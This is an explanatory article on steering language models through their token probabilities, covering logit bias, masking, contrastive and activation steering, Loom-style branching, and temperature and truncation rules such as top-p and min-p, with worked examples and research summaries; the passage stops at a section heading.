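# Logit surfing: steering language models by reading and changing token probabilities

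## What does it mean to steer a model through its token probabilities?

A large language model writes by scoring every possible next piece of text, called a token, turning the scores into probabilities, and drawing one token at random according to them. Somebody who controls the software that runs the model can step in after the scoring to raise one token's score, rule out another, or choose among the candidates by hand. This changes the output without altering the model or its instructions.

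"Logit surfing" is an informal term with no standard definition. Here it means reading a model's token probabilities as it generates text, and changing them or choosing less likely tokens to steer what it writes. Researchers mostly use other names for parts of this process. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (An, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "logit-level steering", while software documentation tends to refer to logit processing or output control.

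### From scores to text

A token is a word or part of a word, often with the neighbouring space attached. English text averages fairly close to one token per word. Other languages need more. For example, Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, count 27 tokens in the 12-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy. A model has a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens of thousands of tokens.

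Given the text so far, the model puts out one number for every token in that vocabulary. This raw score is the token's logit. Logits can be negative and they add up to nothing in particular, so a function named softmax turns them into probabilities. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all of them:

p(token) = exp(logit of the token) / sum of exp(logit) over the whole vocabulary

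The result is the next-token distribution, a set of positive probabilities that add up to 1. APIs usually report the natural logarithm of each probability, called a log-probability or logprob.

Suppose the text so far is "The soup was" and, to keep the arithmetic simple, only four words can follow. The last two columns show the effect of adding 2 to the logit of "salty".

| Next word | Logit | Probability | New logit | New probability |
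|---|---|---|---|---|
| hot | 2 | 64% | 2 | 41% |
| cold | 1 | 24% | 1 | 15% |
| salty | 0 | 9% | 2 | 41% |
| loud | −1 | 3% | −1 | 2% |

The exponentials of the original logits are 7.39, 2.72, 1.00 and 0.37, which add up to 11.48. Dividing each exponential by that total gives the third column.

*The Knobs That Shape the Next Token*, a blog post on decoding, explains the draw by laying the distribution out as a strip of length 1, where each token has a stretch as wide as its probability. The software picks a random number between 0 and 1 and emits the token whose stretch contains it. With the original scores, "hot" runs from 0 to 0.64 and "cold" from 0.64 to 0.88, so a random number of 0.71 yields "cold". After the change, the same number yields "salty".

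The software then appends the drawn token to the text and feeds the longer text back to the model. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with "So long and thanks for", where "all" has a probability of 44 per cent and "the" 33 per cent. If "all" is drawn, the model computes a new distribution in which "the" has a probability of 77 per cent. If "the" had been drawn first, the second distribution would have been different. An intervention at one position therefore affects all later positions, but only through the token that ends up in the text. The input contains no record of whether that token was drawn by chance or resulted from an intervention.

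Both base models and post-trained models run this loop. A base model has been trained only to predict the next token across a very large body of text. It can still answer questions, because an answer is a likely continuation of a question. After "Who wrote 'The Origin of Species'?" and a cue for the answer, "Charles" should score high, and so should "Darwin" after "Charles". A post-trained model is a base model that its developers have trained further to follow instructions and behave as an assistant. One way to do this, which Jurafsky and Martin describe, is to train it on a dataset of instructions paired with suitable responses. A post-trained model also outputs logits, so the same interventions work on it, but its distributions differ from the original base model's.

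### What adding to a logit does

The rise of "salty" from 9 to 41 per cent follows a rule that is easiest to see in odds. A token's odds are its probability divided by the total probability of all other tokens. If z is the token's logit and R is the sum of the exponentials of all the other logits, the token's probability is exp(z) / (exp(z) + R) and the total probability of the other tokens is R / (exp(z) + R), so the odds are exp(z) / R.

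Adding b to the token's logit leaves R unchanged, because R does not contain that logit. The new odds are exp(z + b) / R, which is exp(b) times the old odds, so the change adds b to the log-odds. With b = 2, the odds are multiplied by 7.39. The odds of "salty" rise from about 0.095 to about 0.71, which is a probability of 41 per cent.

The probabilities of the other words all shrink by the same factor, because only their shared denominator has changed. "Hot" is still 2.72 times as likely as "cold". The ratio of any two tokens' probabilities is e to the power of the difference between their logits, so it stays the same when neither logit changes.

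Because the rule is exact, it can also be run backwards. In *Obtaining logprobs from an LLM API*, Finlayson uses it to recover a probability that a service does not display. He adds a known b to the token's logit, reads off the new probability, and divides the resulting odds by exp(b) to get the original odds. The derivation also relies on the fact that adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, since the constant cancels when the logits are converted to probabilities. Only differences between logits matter, so raising the logit of "salty" by 2 has the same effect as lowering every other logit by 2.

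A few things follow that are easy to get wrong in practice.

The same b changes a token's probability by very different amounts depending on where the token starts. A b of 2 raises a token from 9 per cent to 41 per cent and another from 64 per cent to 93 per cent, but it raises one at 0.01 per cent only to about 0.07 per cent. A very unlikely token needs a much larger b to become likely.

Adding the same b to the scores of several tokens multiplies the group's odds by exp(b) and keeps their probabilities in the same proportion to each other. If the software always takes the top-scoring token instead of drawing at random (greedy decoding), a push either changes which token is chosen or has no effect. In the example, a push of 1.9 on "salty" would change nothing, while a push of 2.1 would make it the next word every time.

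Researchers often measure the overall change in a probability distribution with KL divergence. This is the average of the logarithm of the ratio of each token's new probability to its old one, weighted by the new probabilities. It is zero when nothing has changed and about 0.38 in the soup example. Swapping the two distributions gives a different value, about 0.27 in this case.

### Five kinds of intervention

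Any change to a next-token distribution is equivalent to adding a number, possibly minus infinity, to each logit. Steering methods differ in where those numbers come from.

Some methods reshape the whole distribution without regard to which words are in it. Temperature divides every logit by the same number; dividing by 0.5 would raise "hot" from 64 to about 86 per cent. Truncation rules, which drop unlikely tokens before one is sampled, also belong in this group. They make some tokens impossible, but they select those tokens by rank or probability. If "loud" and "salty" swapped probabilities, a truncation rule would treat each as it had treated the other. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024), a survey of generation methods, groups these procedures as "sampling adapters", functions that turn one next-token distribution into another.

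Other methods raise or lower the logits of chosen tokens, as in the worked example. The simplest is a logit bias, a fixed number that the user assigns to particular tokens. An and colleagues use word counts to choose the tokens. From texts labelled by class, such as elementary, intermediate and advanced reading level, they compute each token's log-odds of appearing in one class rather than the others, scaled down where the token is too rare for the count to be reliable. At each step of writing, their method takes the model's most likely next tokens, finds the few with the highest scores for the wanted class, and adds a constant to their logits. Considering only likely tokens is meant to protect fluency, since a typical "elementary" word that makes no sense at that point is not boosted. In their test on reading level with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, accuracy peaked at a constant of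 1.5, which multiplies the odds of the favoured group by about 4.5.

The numbers can also come from a second and third distribution. *OGLS-SD* (2026), a paper on training models to reason, gives the general form:

steered logits = base logits + γ × (positive logits − negative logits)

The positive and negative logits come from the same text under two opposed conditions, and γ sets the strength of the shift. The conditions may be two prompts or two different models. An and colleagues cite earlier work that subtracts the logits of an "anti-expert" model from those of an "expert". If the positive condition gives "salty" a logit of 3, the negative one gives it 1, and the two agree on all other words, then γ = 1 adds exactly 2 to "salty", giving the last column of the table. Taking the difference ensures that words both conditions favour equally get no shift. This contrastive steering takes extra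 computation because each condition needs its own pass through a model, but the shifts adapt to every new position, whereas a fixed bias stays the same throughout.

Forbidding a token means adding minus infinity to its logit, which is called masking. With "hot" masked, the other three words rise to 67, 24 and 9 per cent, keeping their relative proportions. A mask can cover nearly the whole vocabulary. Hugging Face's *Controlling Language Model Generation with NVIDIA's LogitsProcessorZoo* (2024) describes a tool that makes the model answer a multiple-choice question with one of the listed options. For output in a strict format such as JSON, Welleck and colleagues describe pairing the model with a parser, a program that works out at each step which tokens could still lead to a valid text and masks the rest.

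Finally, a person can choose the next token instead of leaving it to random sampling. Mathematically, this is an extreme mask, since choosing one token forbids all the others at that position, but a person makes the choice after looking at the candidates. *logitloom* (2025) is a tool for this, which lets users explore trees of possible continuations on both base and instruction-trained models. The older Loom interface works with longer pieces of text. According to *preface to simulacra and simulation selections from the work*, it generates as many continuations of a prompt as the user asks for and lets the user sift among the branches. Loom is a borderline case of logit surfing because users can choose between finished branches without seeing the logits.

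### Prompts, activations and weights

Most people who want different output from a model change something other than its token probabilities. *Steering Controls*, part of the documentation for IBM's open-source steering toolkit AISteer360, sorts methods by the part of the process they act on and covers whether each one's effect lasts and what access it needs.

Input control means prompting, or editing the text given to the model, and it requires no access to the model's internals. The weights, which are the numbers learned in training, stay fixed. According to Jurafsky and Martin, a prompt changes the context and the activations, which are the intermediate values the network computes before the logits.

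State control edits those activations directly while the model runs. In their toolkit paper, *AI Steerability 360*, Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026) demonstrate it on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user believes. They compute the average difference in activations between paired sycophantic and non-sycophantic answers, then subtract a multiple of it at one layer of a Llama 2 chat model. When a user introduced herself as a renowned researcher with a firm opinion, the unmodified model sided with her, while the steered model declined to take a side.

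Structural control, which includes fine-tuning, changes the model's weights. It is the only one of the four kinds of control whose effect persists by default, and undoing it requires reloading the original weights or reversing the edit. Output control, IBM's term for interventions in decoding, does not change the prompt, activations or weights, and normally requires access to logits or token probabilities. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can use all four kinds of control.

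Steering through token probabilities can overlap with changing the model's input. Contrastive steering with two prompts, for example, changes the input to get the logits it combines. A person who picks the first ten tokens of a reply produces the same context as one who types those tokens as a prefill, which is text placed at the start of the model's reply for it to continue.

All four methods change the next-token distribution. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) analyses activation steering by its effect on that distribution, and describes a "sweet spot" of strength at which the target tokens have gained probability but the distribution has not yet collapsed onto a handful of them. Unlike the others, a fixed change to the logits has an immediate effect that can be calculated with simple arithmetic. Someone who adds 2 to the logit for "salty" can compute the token's new probability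 beforehand, but finding the effect of adding "mention the seasoning" to the prompt requires running the model.

The drawback is that the change comes after the model has finished its computation for that position. A bias can reorder the words the model has already scored, but unlike a prompt, it can't add information, such as the fact that the cook used a whole cup of salt.

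## What can be learned by inspecting and choosing tokens one at a time?

Anyone who steers a model by hand soon has more than one text to keep track of, because a model that draws its tokens at random usually continues the same opening differently each time. Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Multiversal views on language models*, proposed keeping every continuation and extending each in turn, which produces a branching tree. They called the tree a "multiverse", after the interpretation of quantum mechanics in which every possible outcome of a measurement occurs in its own branch.

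### Writing with a tree

They also built a writing tool on this idea, an early version of the Loom interface. It was made for GPT-3, the base model that OpenAI released in 2020. Each node of the tree holds a passage, and writers can return to a neglected branch. One view maps the whole tree and another shows a single branch as continuous prose. Writers can also edit passages, move them elsewhere in the tree, or join two branches so that both lead to the same event.

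Five people tested the tool and wrote the equivalent of thousands of pages with it. Three of them reported a new sense of creative freedom, which is encouraging, but the group was tiny and there was nothing to compare the result to. One problem was that when the interface made generating text easy and editing it hard, users ended up just accepting or rejecting the model's passages and wrote little themselves.

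Branching at fixed intervals wastes most of the branches. After "Once upon a", the token "time" has nearly all the probability, and a branch that starts with any other token will probably be nonsense. Reynolds and McDonell found that GPT-3 often gave its top token more than 99 per cent probability. Their remedy, adaptive branching, draws different tokens at a position until their combined probability passes a threshold. With a threshold of 90 per cent, "Once upon a" would get one branch, while "The soup was" from earlier would get at least three, because "hot" and "cold" together reach only 88 per cent.

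### Reading a fork

Theia Vogel's *logitloom* branches at single tokens and shows their probabilities. The user enters a prompt, and optionally a prefill, and sets three limits:

- *Depth* is the number of tokens the tree extends.
- *Max children* is the largest number of alternatives at each node. The service that runs the model may impose a lower limit, since the tool depends on the logprobs it returns.
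- *Top P* restricts the alternatives further, to those within a probability threshold. Setting it to 100 turns it off.

The tree soon becomes unreadable without tight limits. With four children per node and a depth of six, it can have 5,460 nodes. Vogel advises a lower Top P for base models, which tend to spread their probability over more tokens than post-trained models do.

Each node displays a token with its probability and logprob. "Expand from here" grows the tree below that node. "Add to prefill" copies the path up to that node into the prefill, so the next run starts from there. For a chat model, this only works if the service accepts prefills, because the model has to continue a reply containing tokens it might not have sampled. For a base model, the prompt and prefill form one continuous text.

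*First Cloth* (2026), a short post about the first text written with coloom, a newer Loom-style tool, records a real fork. The prompt was "The two of them sat at the loom, human and machine," and the model was GPT-4's base model. The table gives the five most likely next tokens and one less likely token that the software also drew.

| Next token | Logprob | Probability | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| working | −1.88 | 15.3% | 2.7 |
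| and | −2.39 | 9.2% | 3.4 |
| weaving | −2.88 | 5.6% | 4.2 |
| the | −3.35 | 3.5% | 4.8 |
| their | −3.58 | 2.8% | 5.2 |
| as | −3.78 | 2.3% | 5.5 |

The top five tokens add up to only 36 per cent of the probability, so many different continuations are plausible at this point. The branch beginning with "working" became a romance in which a woman named Becky feels electricity when her fingers brush her companion's. The branch beginning with "as" became a sadder story about a boy whose loom grows into a computer while an old woman becomes more and more alone.

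One continuation from each branch isn't enough to show that a single word turned a romance into a tragedy. Many random draws followed the first token, and a second run from "working" might have been just as sad. Measuring the token's effect would take many continuations from each branch.

Token trees can also help people compare a model's predictions without choosing tokens. *generAItor* (Spinner, Kehlbeck and colleagues, 2024) describes a research tool that shows trees from slightly different prompts side by side. A linguist can test for bias by changing the name of the person in a sentence and seeing which predictions change. The trees come from beam search, which keeps a limited number of the most probable sequences at each step, so they leave out less likely branches that a fiction writer might want. Users can also override the model's choices and fine-tune it on the corrected text.

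### Counting a choice in bits

Information theory measures how much a chooser contributes in bits. Picking a token of probability p supplies −log₂ p bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Picking a token with a probability of 1 in 16 supplies 4 bits, because four such questions can identify one of 16 equally likely options. Dividing a logprob by −0.693 converts it to bits. Picking "working" by hand would have supplied 2.7 bits, and picking "as" would have supplied 5.5.

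This is the same quantity as the KL divergence from the previous section, in different units. A forced choice moves all the probability onto one token, so the divergence of the new distribution from the old one is the logarithm of 1/p.

When software draws a token at random, the random number generator supplies the bits that determine which one is chosen. A person who picks tokens by hand supplies those bits instead and, unlike the generator, can direct every choice toward the same goal.

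The bits from successive picks add up because their probabilities multiply. Twenty picks of 4 bits each total 80 bits, so the model, sampling on its own at those twenty positions, would make all the same picks about once in 10²⁴ attempts. Choosing between finished passages contributes much less per word. Picking one of eight paragraphs supplies at most 3 bits, however long the paragraphs are, though fifty such choices can supply up to 150 bits.

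The bit count measures how unlikely a choice was, which may have little to do with how much the choice matters. Writing "large" where "big" was more likely might take several bits without changing the story.

### Where a choice changes the outcome

*Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) looked for tokens that affect the final answer by sampling many continuations, which the loom example did not do. The researchers had a version of GPT-3.5 write one answer to each of about 30 questions from each of seven tasks. At every position in an answer, they listed up to ten alternative tokens with a probability of at least 5 per cent and generated 30 continuations from each. A second model extracted the final answers. The researchers weighted these by their probabilities to estimate how likely each final answer still was at every position, then used a statistical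 test to look for abrupt shifts in the estimates. The procedure used about a million tokens for each original answer.

The share of answers with at least one abrupt shift varied widely by task. It was 63 per cent for joining the last letters of four names, 43 per cent for multiple-choice knowledge questions, 27 per cent for GSM8K (a set of school maths word problems), and zero for a simple coin-flip puzzle. It was 7 per cent for stories, but the prompt allowed only two endings, so the figure is a poor guide to less constrained fiction.

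In one physics question, the model's working came to 8.9, the correct answer, but the next sentence gave 9.8. At the first digit of that wrong answer, "9" had a probability of 54 per cent and "8" had 29 per cent, so choosing "8" would have taken 1.8 bits. Another question required identifying an actress born on a certain date. The correct name, Robin Tunney, was the leading answer until the model wrote "Mia", after which nearly every continuation gave Mia Sara. Some tokens that changed the answer were much harder to spot. In a problem about electricity use, the most common final answer depended on whether the next token was an opening bracket or "by".

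A path can be stable even when alternative tokens along it would lead to a very different spread of outcomes, and these untaken tokens are the interesting ones for someone choosing by hand. Bigelow and colleagues estimated the chance that drawing tokens at random would produce a whole answer without ever taking such a token. The average was between 13 and 33 per cent, depending on the task. It was 20 per cent for the coin-flip puzzle, even though no answer to that puzzle contained an abrupt shift.

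Thirty continuations give a rough estimate, and a follow-up found that much of the apparent turbulence was noise. *Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026) tested two models with 8 billion parameters on 100 multiple-choice questions, generating 200 continuations per alternative and 1.77 billion tokens in total. With that many samples, the likelihood of each answer changed smoothly along most of the text but jumped suddenly at a few forks. The remaining jitter shrank with the square root of the number of samples, as pure sampling error should. The forks are also narrow, so checking every sixteenth token instead of every fourth more than doubled the error near a fork. Most tokens in such answers are therefore safe to ignore, but finding the exceptions takes close inspection. Neither study covers long, open-ended writing.

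Another way to look for forks, which takes less computation, is to measure how uncertain the model is at each position. The usual measure is entropy, the probability-weighted average of −log p over all tokens, where p is a token's probability. With natural logarithms, entropy is zero when one token is certain, 0.69 for a fair coin toss, and 0.95 for the soup example. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) computed it for more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote while solving competition maths problems. About half the tokens had an entropy below 0.01, and a fifth were above 0.672. The high-entropy tokens tended to be words that begin an argument or change its direction, such as "wait", "however" and "suppose", while the near-certain ones mostly completed words or mathematical expressions.

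To test whether the uncertain fifth of positions mattered more, the researchers sampled tokens there at a different temperature from the rest. Lowering the temperature at uncertain positions hurt accuracy more than lowering it elsewhere. Raising it at uncertain positions worked much better than raising it elsewhere, which could produce nonsense.

They also trained models by reinforcement learning, using only the most uncertain fifth of the tokens to update the weights. A model with 32 billion parameters trained this way averaged 70.7 over six maths benchmarks, compared with 66.6 when trained on all tokens. The gain was much smaller for a model with 8 billion parameters, which averaged 54.2 compared with 53.7. Training on only the other four fifths gave substantially lower scores than training on all tokens.

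This is good evidence that uncertain positions matter as a group, but not that each one is a fork in the sense of *Forking Paths*. High entropy means that several words are plausible, but words such as "however" and "but" may well lead to the same answer. Entropy is better used to decide where to look. *Entropy-Gated Branching for Efficient Test-Time Reasoning* (2025) does this in automatic search, adding branches only where the model is uncertain because branches elsewhere are often near-duplicates. Adaptive branching in Loom uses much the same idea.

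### Branching on the first token

The start of an answer is a particularly good place to intervene. Yang and Holtzman (2025), in *How Alignment Shrinks the Generative Horizon*, measured the effective number of plausible next steps and found that it often falls as a text goes on. Early tokens can also determine what kind of text follows. If a reply to a maths problem opens with a number, the model has given an answer before doing any working.

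Wang and Zhou (2024) used this in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*. They gave base models a bare question, took each of the ten most likely first tokens, and let the model continue from each by choosing the most likely token at every step. One GSM8K problem asks for the price of 16 glasses at $5 each, when every second glass costs 60 per cent of that price. The most likely first token led straight to the wrong answer, "$60.00". The tenth most likely led to a reply that began "We can calculate", worked through the steps and reached the correct answer, $64.

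The procedure still has to pick one of the ten replies without knowing the answer. For each token of a reply's final answer, Wang and Zhou measured the gap in probability between the top two candidates, then averaged these gaps. For the glasses problem, the average gap was 0.99 in the step-by-step reply and 0.03 in the reply that answered at once. Picking the reply with the largest average gap raised accuracy on GSM8K from 34.8 to 63.2 per cent for Google's PaLM-2 Large, and from 9.9 to 25.1 per cent for Mistral-7B.

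Sampling ten replies and taking the most common answer helped much less, reaching 40.6 and 12.9 per cent. Random samples mostly start with the same few likely tokens, so they rarely reach the step-by-step openings. The gain was smaller in a version of Mistral-7B trained to follow instructions, from 31.2 to 38.2 per cent.

The top ten first tokens can also be a poor selection. *GCoT-Decoding* (2026) notes that the highest-ranked ones often lead to clusters of nearly identical wrong replies. Its method takes first tokens at widely spaced ranks that follow the Fibonacci sequence, then returns to the first point of low confidence in each reply and branches again.

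*Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (He, Xiong and colleagues, January 2026) reports a more striking result, though one less directly about tokens. Llama 3.1 8B got 24.5 per cent of GSM8K questions right when told to answer without explanation. Amplifying one internal feature associated with reasoning, only at the first step of the reply, raised accuracy to 73.3 per cent, close to the 79.3 per cent the model reached when told to reason step by step. In the example shown in the paper, the most likely first tokens were "$", "16" and "12" before the change, and the top token afterwards was "Let", as in "Let's work this out". Making the same change a few steps later had almost no effect.

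The timing fits the idea that the opening determines whether the model answers directly or reasons first. But He and colleagues changed the activations, and later positions can draw on those altered activations as well as on the word "Let", so their experiment can't separate the two effects. Forcing the word without changing the activations would be a cleaner test. The change also helps only where step-by-step reasoning helps. On a set of graduate-level science questions, where step-by-step prompting lowered this model's accuracy, it made almost no difference.

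### Was the branch "in the model"?

Wang and Zhou conclude that base models can already reason through many simple problems, and that always choosing the most likely token hides this ability. People who work with Loom-style tools often feel similarly that a striking passage was already in the model and they only found it.

Softmax gives every token a positive probability, so every possible text lies somewhere in the tree, including both correct and botched proofs. A person choosing tokens one at a time could therefore produce any text, even with a model that had learned nothing. If such a model had a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and considered them all equally likely, each choice would supply 16.6 bits, and all the information in the text would come from the person choosing.

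The claim becomes interesting when the branch took little selection to find and whoever selected it didn't already know what it should contain. First-token branching meets both conditions. Choosing one of ten replies supplies at most 3.3 bits, far too few to spell out a calculation with several steps, and the selection rule doesn't use the correct answer, so the working must have come from the model.

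The model could produce this reasoning but had no strong tendency to do so. On the first 100 GSM8K questions, PaLM-2 Large got 44 per cent right by always taking the top token. Wang and Zhou also generated ten replies to each question, each starting with a different one of the model's ten most likely first tokens. When they chose the reply to which the model gave the highest overall probability, accuracy fell to 37 per cent. Choosing by the model's confidence in the final answer gave 72 per cent. The tenth-ranked first token may also be very rare. If its probability were 1 in 1,000, the model would start with it unaided about once in a thousand runs.

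The claim is testable because a small search can fail to find the right path. On a puzzle that tracks a coin through two possible flips, branching raised PaLM-2 Large's accuracy from 70 to 94 per cent. With four possible flips, it raised accuracy only from 48 to 55 per cent. The right path existed somewhere in the tree in both cases, but it was much harder to find among ten replies for the longer puzzle.

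GPT-3 could take in only a limited stretch of text at a time, yet Reynolds and McDonell report that their testers easily kept long stories consistent by choosing among its continuations. Some of that consistency came from clues in the text the model could still see. The rest had to come from the writers, who remembered the earlier chapters and could reject branches that contradicted them. If one continuation in eight fit an event the model could no longer see, choosing it supplied 3 bits of information about the plot. Over a whole novel, such choices can determine a good part of the story, even if the writer never types a word.

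Selection can also happen after the text is written. *First Cloth* highlights a line from the romance, about a lover who is the same whether human or machine, and calls it unprompted. But the prompt had already put a human and a machine together at a loom, and the post's author chose which line to highlight.

Two comparisons help to separate the model's contribution to a text from the chooser's. One is to draw a hundred continuations of the same prompt, keep them all, and count how often the theme appears. The other is to steer the same opening towards the opposite result and compare how many bits each direction takes. If a happy ending and a tragic one each take 5 bits, we learn little about the model from getting the tragic one.

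## What do temperature and cut-off rules change?

Choosing tokens by hand is slow, so most people let software choose. They adjust how it chooses, usually by setting a temperature and a cut-off rule.

### Temperature

Temperature, written T, enters the softmax formula as a divisor of every logit:

p(token) = exp(logit / T) / sum of exp(logit / T) over the whole vocabulary

Here is the effect on the four words that could follow "The soup was":

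| Next word | Logit | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hot | 2 | 86.5% | 64.4% | 45.5% |
| cold | 1 | 11.7% | 23.7% | 27.6% |
| salty | 0 | 1.6% | 8.7% | 16.7% |
| loud | −1 | 0.2% | 3.2% | 10.2% |

A temperature of T raises the ratio between any two probabilities to the power 1/T. "Hot" is 2.72 times as likely as "cold" at T = 1, 7.39 times at T = 0.5, and 1.65 times at T = 2. The ranking of the tokens never changes. As T approaches 0, the probability of the top token approaches 1. T = 0 would mean dividing by zero, so software uses greedy decoding instead, which always takes the top token.

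A high temperature degrades the output much more with a real vocabulary than with four words. Suppose one sensible token has a logit of 15 and 100,000 senseless ones each have a logit of 0. Raising the temperature from T = 1 to T = 2 increases the combined probability of the senseless tokens from 3 per cent to 98 per cent.

Default temperatures are lower than that. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (La Rosa, 2026) lists defaults of 0.6 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.8 for the program llama.cpp, and 1.0 for the OpenAI and Anthropic APIs. Some commercial services no longer let users change the temperature.

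### Rules for cutting the tail

Truncation rules use different criteria for dropping tokens. Top-k keeps the k most likely tokens. Top-p, also called nucleus sampling, adds tokens in order from the most likely until their total probability reaches p. Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the top token's. A newer rule, top-nσ, uses logits instead of probabilities and keeps every token whose logit is within n standard deviations of the highest.

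| Rule and setting | Words kept at T = 1 | Words kept at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| top-k, k = 2 | hot, cold | hot, cold |
| top-p, p = 0.9 | hot, cold, salty | all four |
| min-p, fraction 0.1 | hot, cold, salty | all four |
| top-nσ, n = 1 | hot, cold | hot, cold |

At T = 1, "hot" and "cold" total 88.1 per cent, short of the 90 per cent threshold for top-p, so top-p also keeps "salty". The min-p threshold is a tenth of the top word's 64.4 per cent, or 6.4 per cent, so min-p keeps "salty" but not "loud". At T = 2, the top three words total 89.8 per cent, so top-p also keeps "loud".

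Min-p also loosens as the temperature T rises, but predictably. With a fraction of 0.1, it keeps all tokens whose logits are within 2.3 × T of the highest. Top-nσ doesn't loosen, because raising the temperature shrinks the standard deviation of the logits and the gaps between them by the same factor.

Top-p and min-p keep the same words here, but they differ when the model is nearly certain. *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the five most likely tokens have probabilities of 80, 7, 3, 2 and 1 per cent. Top-p at 0.9 keeps the first three, while min-p at 0.1 keeps only the first because its threshold is 8 per cent.

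All this assumes that the software applies temperature before the cut-off rule, which is common but not universal. If it applies the cut-off rule first, each rule keeps the same tokens at any temperature, and temperature only redistributes probability among them.

### Why cutting helps

Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) found in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* that, in open-ended writing, searching for the most probable text gave bland passages that often got stuck in loops. Sampling from the full distribution also worked badly, because its tail of unlikely tokens was unreliable. They proposed top-p, which discards that tail before sampling, to avoid both problems.

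Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, attribute the bad tail to training. A model's penalty for each token in its training text is −log p, where p is the probability it gave that token. The penalty goes to infinity as p goes to zero, so training pushes the model to give every token at least a little probability. Statisticians call this smoothing. It is useful for scoring text, where even a clumsy sentence needs some probability, but harmful for generating it.

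Suppose that smoothing spreads 1 per cent of the probability at each position evenly over 50,000 tokens. Each token gets only one part in 5 million from it, but a passage of 200 tokens has an 87 per cent chance of including at least one token drawn from that 1 per cent. The model then has to continue a text that contains that token. On this view, truncation is meant to undo the smoothing by removing the tokens that owe their probability to it.

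In *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) proved that discarding tokens below a probability threshold can guarantee that every token drawn has a nonzero probability in the true distribution, which the model is trained to imitate. The threshold also removes some good tokens, and the guarantee does not cover that loss.

Top-p can remove many reasonable next words. When GPT-2 Large starts a text with "Donald", top-p at 0.95 leaves "Trump" as the only possible next word. After "My name", it leaves only "is", though "was" and "'s" would also be good. Hewitt and colleagues point out that such words are far too probable to be just hedging. Their own rule, eta-sampling, keeps any token above a probability threshold, which it lowers when the model is very uncertain. In their study, readers found long GPT-2 texts generated with eta-sampling more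 plausible than those generated with top-p, but preferred human documents to both.

### The dispute over min-p

Nguyen and colleagues claimed that min-p gives better and more varied text than top-p, especially at high temperatures. Their paper was the 18th highest-scoring submission to ICLR 2025, a leading machine learning conference. With the model Mistral 7B at T = 1.5, min-p got 18.4 per cent of GSM8K maths problems right and top-p got 0.7 per cent. At T = 0.7, top-p did slightly better, with 36.1 per cent against 35.2 per cent for min-p. Greedy decoding got 39.4 per cent, so min-p at T = 1.5 had less than half the accuracy of greedy decoding. They also reported that 54 people who rated stories by Llama 3 70B gave min-p higher scores.

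Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, reexamined the data and found that the original min-p paper had left out a third of the human ratings, those for plain sampling with no cut-off. They ran twelve comparisons of min-p with plain sampling and top-p. Five were significant at the usual 5 per cent level, and only one remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. The original analysis had pooled all settings, including one with top-p at 0.1, which is so strict that it leaves very little variety.

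They then tested nine models, each in a base and a post-trained version, on GSM8K at temperatures from 0 to 3, trying the same number of settings for each truncation rule. In a companion blog post, Schaeffer (2025) reports that the choice of rule made little difference for 15 of the 18 models and that top-p did better for the other three. In a rerun with a different prompt format, min-p came out ahead for two Gemma models.

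Nguyen and colleagues added the missing ratings and withdrew a claim that 54,000 software repositories used min-p, which reviewers had cited in its favour. They also ran a second human study, using complete stories and software that applied temperature before the cut-off. At T = 1, the two rules scored about the same. At T = 2, min-p at 0.05 scored 6.0 out of 10 for quality and top-p at 0.95 scored 1.4, but with stricter settings min-p scored 7.5 and top-p 7.4. At T = 3, the stricter min-p scored 5.8, while top-p fell to 1.2.

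Schaeffer and colleagues replied that min-p outperforms other methods only at temperatures where its own scores are worse than at a lower temperature. That seems right as advice for someone who just wants good stories. But it doesn't refute the narrower claim that min-p holds up better at high temperatures, and later work supports that claim.

La Rosa ran thirteen open-weight models through one pipeline at temperatures of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3. As the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, six of them lost between 17 and 38 points on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, while the other seven lost at most 10. The six lost points because their replies ran on until they hit the length limit or never gave an answer, not because they chose more wrong answers. At 1.3, every truncation rule recovered some of this loss. For models that handled high temperatures well, no rule beat plain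 sampling at 0.7 or 1.0, though 50 questions per test were too few to rule out a gain of up to 9 points.

Training seems to affect how fragile a model is. Llama 3.1 8B lost 38 points, while Hermes 3, made from the same base model with different post-training, lost 19.

Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*, reach much the same conclusion, and three of them also worked on the min-p paper. They had Qwen3.5-9B fix 100 real software bugs by issuing commands, where one stray character can make a command invalid. These are the percentages of bugs fixed:

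| Rule | T = 1 | T = 1.5 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| plain sampling | 34 | 0 | 0 |
| top-k, k = 50 | 37 | 3 | 0 |
| top-p, p = 0.9 | 36 | 1 | 0 |
| min-p, fraction 0.1 | 35 | 50 | 16 |
| top-nσ, n = 1 | 36 | 45 | 51 |

The rules' results differ because they let through different numbers of tokens. In a separate test on long stories, the median for top-p rose from 2 tokens at T = 1 to about 90,000 at T = 2, while the median for min-p rose from 1 to 14 and the median for top-nσ stayed at 1. When Roush and colleagues chose the permitted tokens at T = 1 and applied temperature only afterwards, min-p's output kept its quality up to T = 3.

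Top-nσ is safe at a high temperature partly because it is so often greedy. A median of 1 means that, at roughly half of the positions or more, the software has only one token to choose from, so raising the temperature can't add variety there.

The pattern also depends on the model. With Gemma 4 31B, all the rules did about equally well at T = 1.5. Roush and colleagues suspect this is because the model caps its own logits, but didn't test it.

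### Does temperature matter for reasoning models?

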